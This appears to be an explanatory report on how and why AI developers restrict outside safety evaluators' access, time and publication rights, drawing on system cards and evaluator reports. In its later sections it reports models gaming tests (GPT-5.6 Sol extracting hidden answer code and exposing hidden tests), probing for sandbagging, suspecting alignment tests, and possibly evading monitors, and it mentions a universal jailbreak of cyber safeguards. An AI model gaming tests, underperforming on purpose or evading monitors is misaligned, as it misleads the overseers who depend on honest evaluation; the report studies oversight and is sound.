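# Judging Why AI Developers Limit Outside Testing: Security, Commercial and Schedule Motives

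## What outside testers are given and why a developer might give less

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that build the most capable AI models let external evaluators, either private groups or government bodies, test those models for dangerous abilities and for unwanted behaviour such as deception. The evaluators' findings can influence whether a company releases a model and with what safeguards. These findings often appear in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its testing and risks.

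Before release, an evaluator depends on the developer for nearly everything it works with. The developer picks the version of the model, decides what its staff may explain, sets the dates and usually keeps some say over the final report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes assessments arranged through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, with developers able to substantially influence timing, scope and publication. The paper also accepts that many details about a model are legitimately confidential. A limit on testing may therefore be ordinary caution, or it may shield the company from criticism, and an outsider often can't tell which from the limit alone.

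### Who the evaluators are and when they come in

Four outside testers come up repeatedly. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews the safety claims that developers write about themselves. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Its *Scheming research* lists, for example, a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that covered deception, scheming and sabotage. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has worked with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to examine developers' safeguards as well as their models. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests how well models can hack.

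Outside testers get access at different stages of a model's development. In July 2025 survey answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its outside testers had received early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved before the model was finished) and then the final launch candidates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently outside tests often began with the final checkpoint, shortly before the public launch. These accounts can both be true, since an "early" checkpoint may arrive only days before the last one. Apollo considers final-checkpoint testing too late because a model can do serious harm while a company is still using it internally. Apollo was seeking a deeper role in testing at the time, though its argument doesn't depend on that.

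Since autumn 2026, some evaluators have worked inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

### The kinds of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) surveyed published evaluation reports and standards and distinguished between access to the model, information about it, and time, which people tend to treat as one.

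At the lowest level of model access, evaluators get nothing before release and can test only the commercial product, with its filters and usage limits. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the model's responses, sometimes including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. At this level, a developer can also supply a "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual refusals, or switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. Without either of these, a tester may not learn whether a model that refused a dangerous question could have answered it.

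Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works. The evaluator might see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, which gives a more reliable estimate of performance from fewer runs, or might train the model further on data the evaluator chooses. White-box access shows all of the model's internal states and training signals. Charnock and colleagues call it the best way to find hidden behaviour but also the riskiest for the developer, since someone who can see that much could begin to reconstruct the model. They write that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried it on a closed commercial model.

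Information covers four subjects, and Charnock and colleagues grade disclosure on each of them.

| Subject | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources left out; sensitive topics left in | Share of the data that could aid misuse | Detailed composition, how staff selected it, controlled searches |
| Deployment set-up | Standing instructions to the model; tools it can use | Non-public tool and data settings | Design of the software built around the model |
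| Internal evaluations | Bare statements, such as whether internal results conflict | Methods, sample sizes, margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safety measures | A list | Design, thresholds and performance figures | Direct access to the filters and the data behind them |

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators have often had much less time. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think that in one to three weeks, a team can run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

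Developers can limit testers' access to the model, the information they receive or the time they have, and more of one doesn't make up for too little of another. An evaluator who can only send prompts may miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, however good their documentation. An evaluator with five days has little use for detailed documentation of the training data, so a tight deadline can make withholding it look harmless. Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels and judge that the middle level, with grey-box access, substantial information and at least 20 business days, is clearly feasible for developers. They worked from public information and acknowledge that companies may provide something different in practice.

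The taxonomy should include the right to publish, because unpublished findings can't inform anyone outside the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts. Evaluators may use their work for non-commercial research, but they must submit it for written approval before publishing. OpenAI's confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and whatever the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. METR worked under looser terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether any finding depended on it.

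Calling something a restriction implies a comparison with a baseline, such as the Code's 20 days or what the same developer gave another evaluator. There is less to compare with for embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for the information they should see.

### Security, commerce and the calendar

A security motive is the wish to prevent theft, leaks, misuse or harm arising from the testing itself. A developer might refuse to send out a helpful-only model because a dishonest evaluator, or a thief with the evaluator's password, could use it to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think such leaks are unlikely but take the risk seriously. Attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves had stolen one of its access keys, though the key only gave access to public models.

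A developer has a commercial motive when it limits testing to protect its trade secrets, competitive position, reputation or legal position. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern that findings could reveal trade secrets.

A schedule motive is the wish to keep a launch date or save staff time. Suppose a company plans to launch in ten days and offers evaluators one week. It may have nothing to hide and no fear of leaks, and may be limiting the test only because a longer one would delay the launch.

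Several explanations fall outside these motives, including a shortage of staff. Somebody has to set up secure accounts and supervise the visitors, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may employ nobody with experience of such work, or nobody with time for it. A schedule motive is different because the company has the staff but chooses to use them elsewhere.

The law can also limit what developers share. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that training data may contain users' personal information, so even a private transfer could conflict with data protection rules. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report, quotes Anthropic's examples of what it may ask METR to redact, which include customer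 data and privileged communications with lawyers. In these cases, the disclosure itself would create the liability. A company that hides its training data so that copyright holders can't sue over it, another possibility Bucknall and colleagues raise, is protecting its legal position, which is a commercial motive.

Governments can also forbid a developer to share a model, or press it not to. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute, and that the refusal had raised fears in Britain that Washington would become the sole reviewer of frontier AI. An official instruction, a crowded launch schedule or a commercial preference would explain such a refusal equally well.

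Finally, the limit may come from the evaluator or the test. Evaluators also keep secrets, since a test loses its value once its questions leak into a model's training data. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that measures reasoning. Evaluators tested OpenAI's o3 only on the "semi-private" questions, because OpenAI operated the interface and could in principle have logged the fully secret ones.

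Other tests are too large for most outsiders. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could make them through further training. It asked outside assessors to review the method rather than repeat the experiment, saying that few organisations beyond the major laboratories have the infrastructure to do so. That is a fair reason, but a developer can lend infrastructure if it wants to.

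### Why the labels blur

A company that keeps its training method secret protects both its commercial interests and security, because a competitor or a hostile government could copy the method to build its own model. Bucknall and colleagues find the same overlap in the details of safety filters. If those details leak, attackers learn how to get around the filters, the developer's reputation suffers, and rivals gain valuable engineering knowledge.

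Broad use of the word "security" makes motives harder to judge. Charnock and colleagues' list of security risks includes leaks of intellectual property and even the embarrassment that would follow if a model's worrying behaviour became public. A company spokesperson who uses the word that broadly can honestly cite "security" and mean trade secrets. In its October post, Anthropic gives security and commercial reasons in the same sentence, explaining that some information "could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive". The reader has to guess which reason applies to any particular item withheld.

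The date an evaluator receives a model is just as ambiguous. Access six days before launch could mean that the company is rushing, or that its engineers had only just finished the model. Developers keep changing models until late, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a version shared 20 business days before launch may differ too much from the one released. But a company whose engineers run late can usually postpone the launch, and if it chose not to, the launch date still limited the time for testing.

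### Stated reason, main motive and effect

OpenAI's rule on publication shows why it helps to distinguish a restriction's stated reason, its effect and its main motive. OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' reports to protect confidentiality and check facts. The effect is that an evaluator can't publish findings about an unreleased model without written permission. Neither the stated reason nor the effect reveals the main motive, which is the consideration without which OpenAI would not have imposed the rule. A clause that lets a company hold back bad news may have come from a lawyer who was thinking only of trade secrets, but a restriction can ruin a test even when its motive is innocent.

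Under the definition of a main motive, we test a consideration by asking whether the restriction would still exist without it. Sometimes this test doesn't identify a single main motive. Security and commercial worries may each have been enough alone, so removing either one would change nothing, or the developer may have imposed the restriction only because it had both worries. In either case, the developer had a mixed motive.

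A developer might refuse to hand over a helpful-only model because, it says, someone might steal it. If the evaluator's computers are poorly protected and no safer arrangement is available, the concern is genuine and the refusal is proportionate. If the evaluator offers to work on the developer's premises and machines, and the security team still refuses because the idea makes it nervous, the precaution is excessive but sincere. If the security team fears theft while the communications team fears bad publicity from the transcripts, the motive is mixed. The security concern is a pretext only if it did not decide the matter and the company cites it to hide the real reason, such as fear of a bad headline.

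A developer can therefore use a real danger as a pretext. In this example, models do get stolen, but the company might not have cared. So proving that a risk exists, or that a precaution goes too far, doesn't settle whether a developer is being honest. If Charnock and colleagues are right that grey-box access poses little security risk, a company that refuses it on security grounds is overcautious but may still be honest.

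### What hangs on the answer

Each motive calls for a different remedy. A developer worried about security can offer safer forms of access, such as those Charnock and colleagues describe: interfaces that let evaluators examine a model's internals while the model stays on the developer's servers, accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything a visitor opens, and on-site rooms for reading sensitive documents. If the problem is the schedule, evaluators need to start earlier or stop tying their work to launches. The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used the second approach, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI providing their most capable internal models during a fixed assessment window. If the developer is short of staff, a dedicated contact person and standard terms may be enough.

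Commercial motives are harder to address with technical measures, because the company does stand to lose something. Contracts can reduce the loss by specifying in advance what the developer may redact. If that isn't enough, the incentives have to change, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write auditing requirements into their purchasing rules.

An evaluator who misjudges why a developer limits testing can waste effort or lose access. The evaluator could spend a year building a secure facility for a developer that actually fears publicity, and the developer would then find another objection. If the evaluator instead accuses a developer that sincerely fears theft of using security as a pretext, the developer can invite someone else next time, because much of this testing is voluntary.

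## Establishing what was restricted, from system cards and evaluators' reports

A reader has to establish how a developer limited a test before asking why. Most of the evidence is in the system card, which the developer writes, and the evaluator's report, which the developer may have reviewed before publication. Both tend to mention access only briefly, in a sentence about dates or a footnote on independence, and they don't always agree.

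To establish what was restricted, a reader can identify the model and exact version the evaluator tested, then list what the developer provided and what it withheld, noting the source for each entry. The reader can then compare the list with a baseline, such as the access given for the developer's earlier models, the terms another evaluator got, or what the company's own staff could see. METR's tests of OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025) show how easy it is to make a mistake at each step.

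### Building the record

OpenAI (2025) wrote in the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, and later in its survey answers, that outside assessors had access to both early checkpoints and launch candidates. The card also says that METR evaluated "earlier checkpoints". Someone who read only the first statement would think METR had tested the released model. The second statement doesn't prove that OpenAI refused METR the final version, since METR may have received it too late to use. An accurate entry would be "METR tested earlier checkpoints; unclear whether it had the final one".

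Testing a checkpoint instead of the final model matters more the more the two differ, and outsiders can't measure that difference. According to The Decoder, which drew on a Financial Times report about OpenAI's testing, a former technical employee said that testing checkpoints is bad practice, and OpenAI replied that they are nearly identical to the final models.

The next step is to list what METR received. For o3, OpenAI reported giving METR 15 days of access, "a subset" of its internal evaluation results, and some context to help METR interpret METR's own results. The rest of the internal results go in the "withheld" column. The chain of thought is harder to classify. METR saw no sign in o3's outputs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. But OpenAI, summarizing METR's report, adds that sandbagging might not show up in outputs and that detecting it reliably will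 probably require analyzing a model's internal reasoning. This suggests that METR couldn't read o3's reasoning, but the record should mark that as an inference.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR had three weeks to evaluate the model, all the key background information it requested, and access to the model's reasoning in some of its assessments. The terms OpenAI gave METR for o3 four months earlier look tight by comparison. But METR may have learned more about GPT-5 partly because it had worked out what to ask. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a new "assurance checklist" of questions for the developer, and says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

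According to the same system card, Apollo Research had rate-limited access to GPT-5's reasoning and also tested a helpful-only version. The UK AI Security Institute received prototype safeguards, the design of OpenAI's monitoring system and the reasoning of the models that do the monitoring. OpenAI mentions no such material in its account of METR's work. But METR was testing whether GPT-5 could act dangerously on its own, while the UK institute was trying to break the filters that stop people getting help with weapons. METR therefore had less use for most of what the UK institute received, so the institute's access is a poor baseline for judging METR's.

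Other baselines lead to conflicting conclusions. Three weeks is three times as long as METR had for GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, but about five business days short of the 20 in the EU's Code of Practice. METR also got access later than OpenAI's own staff, regardless of how long that access lasted. Like Apollo, METR was worried about internal use, because the best time to act on any serious risk it found would already have passed.

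The passage on METR in each system card is the developer's account. "All requested" information may mean that the developer was open or that the evaluator asked for little. The information may also be only an assurance. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025, OpenAI told it that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that no known evidence directly contradicted METR's core results. METR wrote that it had assumed these statements were true without independently verifying them. The record should therefore attribute them to OpenAI.

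### Days of access and days of testing

Time is the easiest limit to compare because it is reported as a number. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the public statements on how long outside evaluators had new models before release. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The post tells readers to go to the original sources for anything they need to rely on, so it works best as an index to those sources.

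These are some of its entries, with a note on what each figure counts.

| Model | Evaluator | Time | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | From first access to the end of testing |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week | Most of the work in METR's report |
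| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | Work, by OpenAI's and METR's accounts |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | Evaluation work, after access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days | From first access to launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 days | Working days |
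| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | Assessment of two checkpoints |

The figures measure different things, so ranking them would be misleading. Even the two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since 15 working days is three calendar weeks. METR described the o3 period as "only three weeks", which shows that it thought the time was short.

miclchen adds several warnings. The list includes only models for which someone disclosed a duration, and many outside tests have no published duration at all, so it may not represent the industry. The version an evaluator tested may also differ meaningfully from the one the public received. And access seven days before launch doesn't mean seven days of testing.

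METR's dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how large that last gap can be. METR describes the evaluation as taking place over two weeks, which is fair for the whole engagement. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and on 11 November it learned that the second was to count as final. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. Apart from passages clearly about the early checkpoint, every result in the report dates from after that warning. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version on 14 November, two days after the warning, and published on 19 November.

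Bugs also commonly happen by accident, and the log gives no evidence that OpenAI wanted METR to lose the week. A record of only "two days of valid testing before the draft" would describe the limit correctly without showing whether OpenAI intended it.

The log also records that OpenAI let METR see the model's reasoning from the second day, but "without zero data retention", which means OpenAI didn't promise to delete what METR sent and received. METR examined the reasoning in only 81 test runs and said it hoped to cover all its main tests in future. It doesn't say why the sample was so narrow. METR may have wanted to keep its private test questions off OpenAI's servers, or it may have run out of time.

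The table doesn't show a steady trend in how much time developers give evaluators. METR's evaluation periods with OpenAI rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But METR regarded the last model as a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, so it may have needed less work.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a harder case. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Anthropic's system card doesn't give the length of Apollo's access, and Apollo has indicated that its real testing window was shorter than those dates imply. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected developing the experiments to take significant time. Lack of time plainly mattered, but the list doesn't record whether Apollo asked for longer or whether Anthropic refused.

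### When the test fails for another reason

Some caveats describe a failure that better access wouldn't have prevented. One example is in METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. METR tries to measure a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got three very different answers and considered none of them a robust measurement.

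The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success raises the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

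METR had deep access by the standards of its earlier work. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. It also gave METR the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its coding software, updated answers to a questionnaire about risk, and accounts of incidents inside the company. More time or documents wouldn't have helped METR decide how to score a stolen answer. Readers can test any caveat by asking whether the problem would remain if the developer had given the evaluator everything it could. Here it would, so the failed measurement is no evidence of a restriction.

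The same report does describe a limit, though less prominently. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed. But if later models misbehave less, METR wrote, developers will need to know whether training made them better behaved or only better at evading the monitors. It added that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't settle this, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems. METR doesn't say that it asked for such access and OpenAI refused, so the record should attribute the limit to the format of the test.

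### How publication review filters the evidence

Developers also review evaluators' reports before publication. METR wrote its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and each opens with a note that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval". The communications team's involvement could reflect concern about reputation or ordinary company procedure, so it is weak evidence of motive.

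METR explains the arrangement in a footnote, which it repeats almost word for word in the later report. METR considers it very reasonable for a developer to check that an outside report doesn't accidentally disclose sensitive intellectual property. METR and OpenAI informally agreed that the review was for confidentiality and not for approving conclusions about risk, and METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

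By METR's account, the review changed nothing of substance, although OpenAI formally had the power to change a great deal.

METR's October 2025 review of OpenAI's further-training experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, documents information that OpenAI withheld. Among its 17 recommendations, METR urged OpenAI to set out clear criteria for classing a model as "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI requires extra safeguards. OpenAI didn't publish any. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, meaning thresholds fixed in advance. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for setting them.

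METR's description of this exchange originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. METR removed the mention at the request of OpenAI, which considers the contents of pre-release drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions and takeaways did not change.

They may well have, but readers lost some of the evidence behind them. Readers can't tell whether the draft contained criteria that OpenAI later dropped or the difference was trivial, and they can't tell why OpenAI objected. An employee applying a blanket rule about drafts would have asked for the same deletion as one who found the comparison embarrassing.

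The gpt-oss review also states the limits on its scope. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. This deadline is better evidence of motive than most limits are, because it makes sense mainly if a release date is close. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had invited suggestions for mitigations, or ways to reduce the danger, but the version METR worked under did not. METR does not explain the change.

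Sometimes the missing material is described elsewhere. Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions from the GPT-5 report in a comment on the online forum LessWrong. METR had removed details and wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report it gave OpenAI on 1 August. Sato added that none of this affected the conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public report that METR didn't intend as formal oversight. The list is more useful than an assurance alone because readers can see what kinds of material were removed.

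To estimate how capable OpenAI's models might become within six months of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had to guess how long OpenAI might already have been using a similar model internally, and chose 60 days. METR later received confidential information from OpenAI that made it more confident in its final, conservative upper bound, a time horizon of 20 hours. Outsiders can see the guess and the bound but have to take the confidential information on trust.

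If an evaluator's complaint about access is still in a report after the developer has reviewed it, the limit very probably existed, because the developer had a chance to object. A report without complaints shows much less. The evaluator may have had all the access it wanted, or a complaint may have been removed during review or never written.

Readers can check more of a review when the developer sets looser terms. METR (2026) saw the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's decisions about what to remove against four criteria. For the review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR (2026) published both its original and its updated versions, each with an appendix on the differences. Readers can use these to check how METR's judgement changed, which they can't do with the gpt-oss review.

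The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report* went further in one respect by giving the four participating companies no right to approve the public report. They could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that several interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Any company could also withdraw without public mention at any point before approving the release of its information. METR doesn't say that any did, but readers can't rule it out from the list of participants.

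### Evaluators who hope to return

Evaluators may also hold back voluntarily. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other companies have given it access and tokens (the units of text developers charge for), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its website lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them partnerships with a developer. The three it wrote without company involvement all cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, which anyone can download.

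METR wrote in the *Frontier Risk Report* that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but such a report will mention fewer restrictions than the evaluator noticed. Much of this is ordinary editorial judgement, and an evaluator that published every weak criticism would deserve less trust.

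An evaluator that wants deeper access, however, has some reason to stress the shortcomings of its current access. METR, for example, publishes proposals under which developers would work with it to produce and share more evidence about their internal use of AI. It is therefore safer to rely on the specific parts of a caveat, such as a date, a version number or a document the evaluator asked for and didn't get, than on words like "limited" or "short".

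### One caveat, clause by clause

Most caveats establish that a limit existed but not why. OpenAI, for example, said that METR saw "a subset" of its results for o3 but gave no reason. A caveat about GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is more useful to examine closely because it does give a cause.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people using GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. In six hours of expert work, it developed a universal jailbreak, a technique that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes what happened next in two sentences, which are broken down below.

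| Clause | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "OpenAI subsequently made several updates to the safeguard stack" | The released safeguards differ from the ones the institute broke | Whether the updates stop the jailbreak |
| "a configuration issue in the version provided" | OpenAI did supply a version, so it didn't refuse a second test outright | What the fault was, who caused it, and when anyone noticed |
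| "meant UK AISI was unable to verify" | The institute didn't complete the check; OpenAI blames the fault | Whether the institute would otherwise have had enough time |
| "the effectiveness of the final configuration" | The gap concerns the final cyber safeguards | Nothing about the tests of the model's hacking ability, which the institute did carry out |
| "remains committed to working with UK AISI on safeguards" | OpenAI says it intends to continue | When, and whether the institute will repeat this test |

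Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), a newsletter article, reported that the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration and argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The article doesn't mention the configuration issue. Its main point still holds, because the institute didn't verify the safeguards, whatever the cause. But someone who read only the article might conclude that OpenAI had refused the test, whereas the system card describes a fault.

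OpenAI's account explains only why the institute couldn't use the version it had for the check. It doesn't explain why OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the institute could test a working version. The company may have put its launch date first, or it may have learned of the fault too late. It may also have felt sure enough of the safeguards without the institute's check, since it reported that the final safeguards had blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other external testing campaigns.

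## Collecting the reasons developers have stated

OpenAI explained the failed check on GPT-5.5 in the same sentence that reported it, which is rare. A reader usually has to gather stated reasons from policy posts, survey answers, interviews and letters to politicians, or from evaluators' reports that quote the developer. Each entry in the record should give the speaker's exact words, the date and the limit under discussion, because it is easy to mistake a company's general statement for an explanation of a specific limit.

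Many of the clearest statements explain why a company kept something from the public, including its competitors. A good reason for keeping information from a competitor may be a poor one for keeping it from an evaluator who has signed a nondisclosure agreement.

Some replies to reporters sound like reasons but only defend the practice. For example, OpenAI defended testing checkpoints by saying that they barely differ from the final models, which doesn't explain why it tests them.

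### What OpenAI told the public about GPT-4 and o1

In March 2023, OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size and architecture, the computing power used to train it, and how the company built its training data. OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. Insiders seldom rank a company's reasons in public, so his statement helps outsiders judge which one mattered more.

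OpenAI also wrote that it planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness. So by its own account, neither concern ruled out showing the material to a trusted outsider.

The second statement dates from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI showed users a summary of the reasoning and hid the raw chain of thought, saying it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. It hoped to read the raw text for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. Monitoring would work only if OpenAI didn't train the model to keep its reasoning presentable, and OpenAI didn't want to show users the unpolished result. The competitive worry was presumably that rivals could train their own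 models on the text.

OpenAI cited competitive advantage as a reason to hide o1's reasoning from users, but it has since shared its models' reasoning with evaluators under contract. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR and Apollo Research have used reasoning traces in their tests of its models since GPT-5. OpenAI provides the traces where an evaluator needs them to assess deception, sandbagging or a model's awareness of being tested. METR also received raw chains of thought from Anthropic, Google and Meta for the Frontier Risk Report pilot in early 2026. Anyone who cites the o1 announcement to explain a limit on an evaluator therefore needs further evidence.

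Evaluators who see only a model's answers can miss signs that it suspects a test, as Apollo's evaluation of GPT-5.5 shows. Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, which suggested that it wasn't sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test. Apollo found no such signs in the comparison samples.

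### The 2024 argument about staff and set-up

In 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a different kind of reason when he told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Evaluators had little access to unreleased models at the time. METR had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since. Politico may have quoted only part of a longer answer, and Clark may have meant more than technical difficulty.

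Anthropic had also said that its work with METR required "significant science and engineering support", without saying what for. Someone involved in that work, apparently on METR's side, later gave details in an online discussion. Anthropic was overhauling the systems that ran its models, while the testers needed one model to stay available at high volume and with proper access control. Both organisations were also growing quickly and kept changing their points of contact.

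This account is better evidence than Clark's remark because it describes particular obstacles and comes from someone who had no obvious reason to make excuses for Anthropic. The problems it describes should ease with time. A company rebuilding its infrastructure in 2023 could fairly cite set-up difficulties, but that explanation is weaker after several rounds of testing with the same evaluator.

The same person rejected the more general claim that sharing a model is hard. Once the systems are in place, giving an outsider access is "a button you click", though the developer has to trust the evaluator not to leak information or damage its reputation without good cause. If access is that easy to give and companies still hesitate, the obstacle may be trust, which would again point to security and commercial motives. The writer proposed that whenever at least ten people at a developer can use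 a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. This would take little extra engineering, since the developer would already have set up accounts for its own staff.

Google gave outside groups a February 2024 checkpoint of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model for several weeks and let them turn the safety filters down or off. Some groups worked on it full time and others one to three days a week. Basic access was clearly practical for a company of Google's size, but it may not have been as easy for Anthropic, which was much smaller.

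An Anthropic employee argued that no outside organisation could yet carry out a proper audit of the company. A critic replied that METR had said it was keen to try auditing but had lacked the access for a proper evaluation. Both could be right, since evaluators can hardly build the skills for deep audits without being allowed to do any. A METR staff member thought the companies' willingness to share was a bigger bottleneck than METR's own capacity, especially for work that takes METR little effort, such as commenting on a company's testing plan.

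One participant also reported that somebody at a leading developer had called outside evaluators very slow and said the company was "far better at eliciting capabilities" from its own models. This claim is second-hand and anonymous, so it deserves little weight. It still belongs here because a developer who believed it would limit access even if it had no worries about theft, rivals or launch dates.

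Deep access with hands-on support takes substantial staff time, whereas an account on a finished model takes little. The companies rarely specified which of the two they were calling difficult, and outsiders could not tell. In 2026, Charnock and colleagues still list staff capacity and security as the two main challenges of wider access, and think companies can probably overcome both.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say now

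In its November 2025 post on outside testing, OpenAI explained several of its terms. Evaluators sign nondisclosure agreements so that OpenAI can show them non-public material. OpenAI wants them to publish "without compromising confidential information or intellectual property". By default, it provides models and information that it intends to make public or that are ready for production, though the post gives no reason for this default. It gives deeper access, such as to helpful-only models, when an evaluation requires it, and says that such access needs strict security measures.

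Protecting intellectual property is an openly commercial reason, but protecting confidential information is harder to classify. In one contract excerpt, "confidential information" also covers the company's finances, customers, suppliers and research, and the terms of the agreement. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years but keeps them for trade secrets as long as they remain trade secrets. A contract written mainly to prevent misuse would presumably protect dangerous information for longer, whether or not it was a trade secret. But lawyers reuse clauses like these, so the wording is only slight evidence of what worried OpenAI about any particular test.

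Anthropic has tended to give several reasons at once. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes protections against the use of its models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it redacted the public version because the internal one contained proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses it was still refining. The third reason is neither a security reason nor a commercial one. Unfinished analysis can mislead readers or embarrass the people who wrote it.

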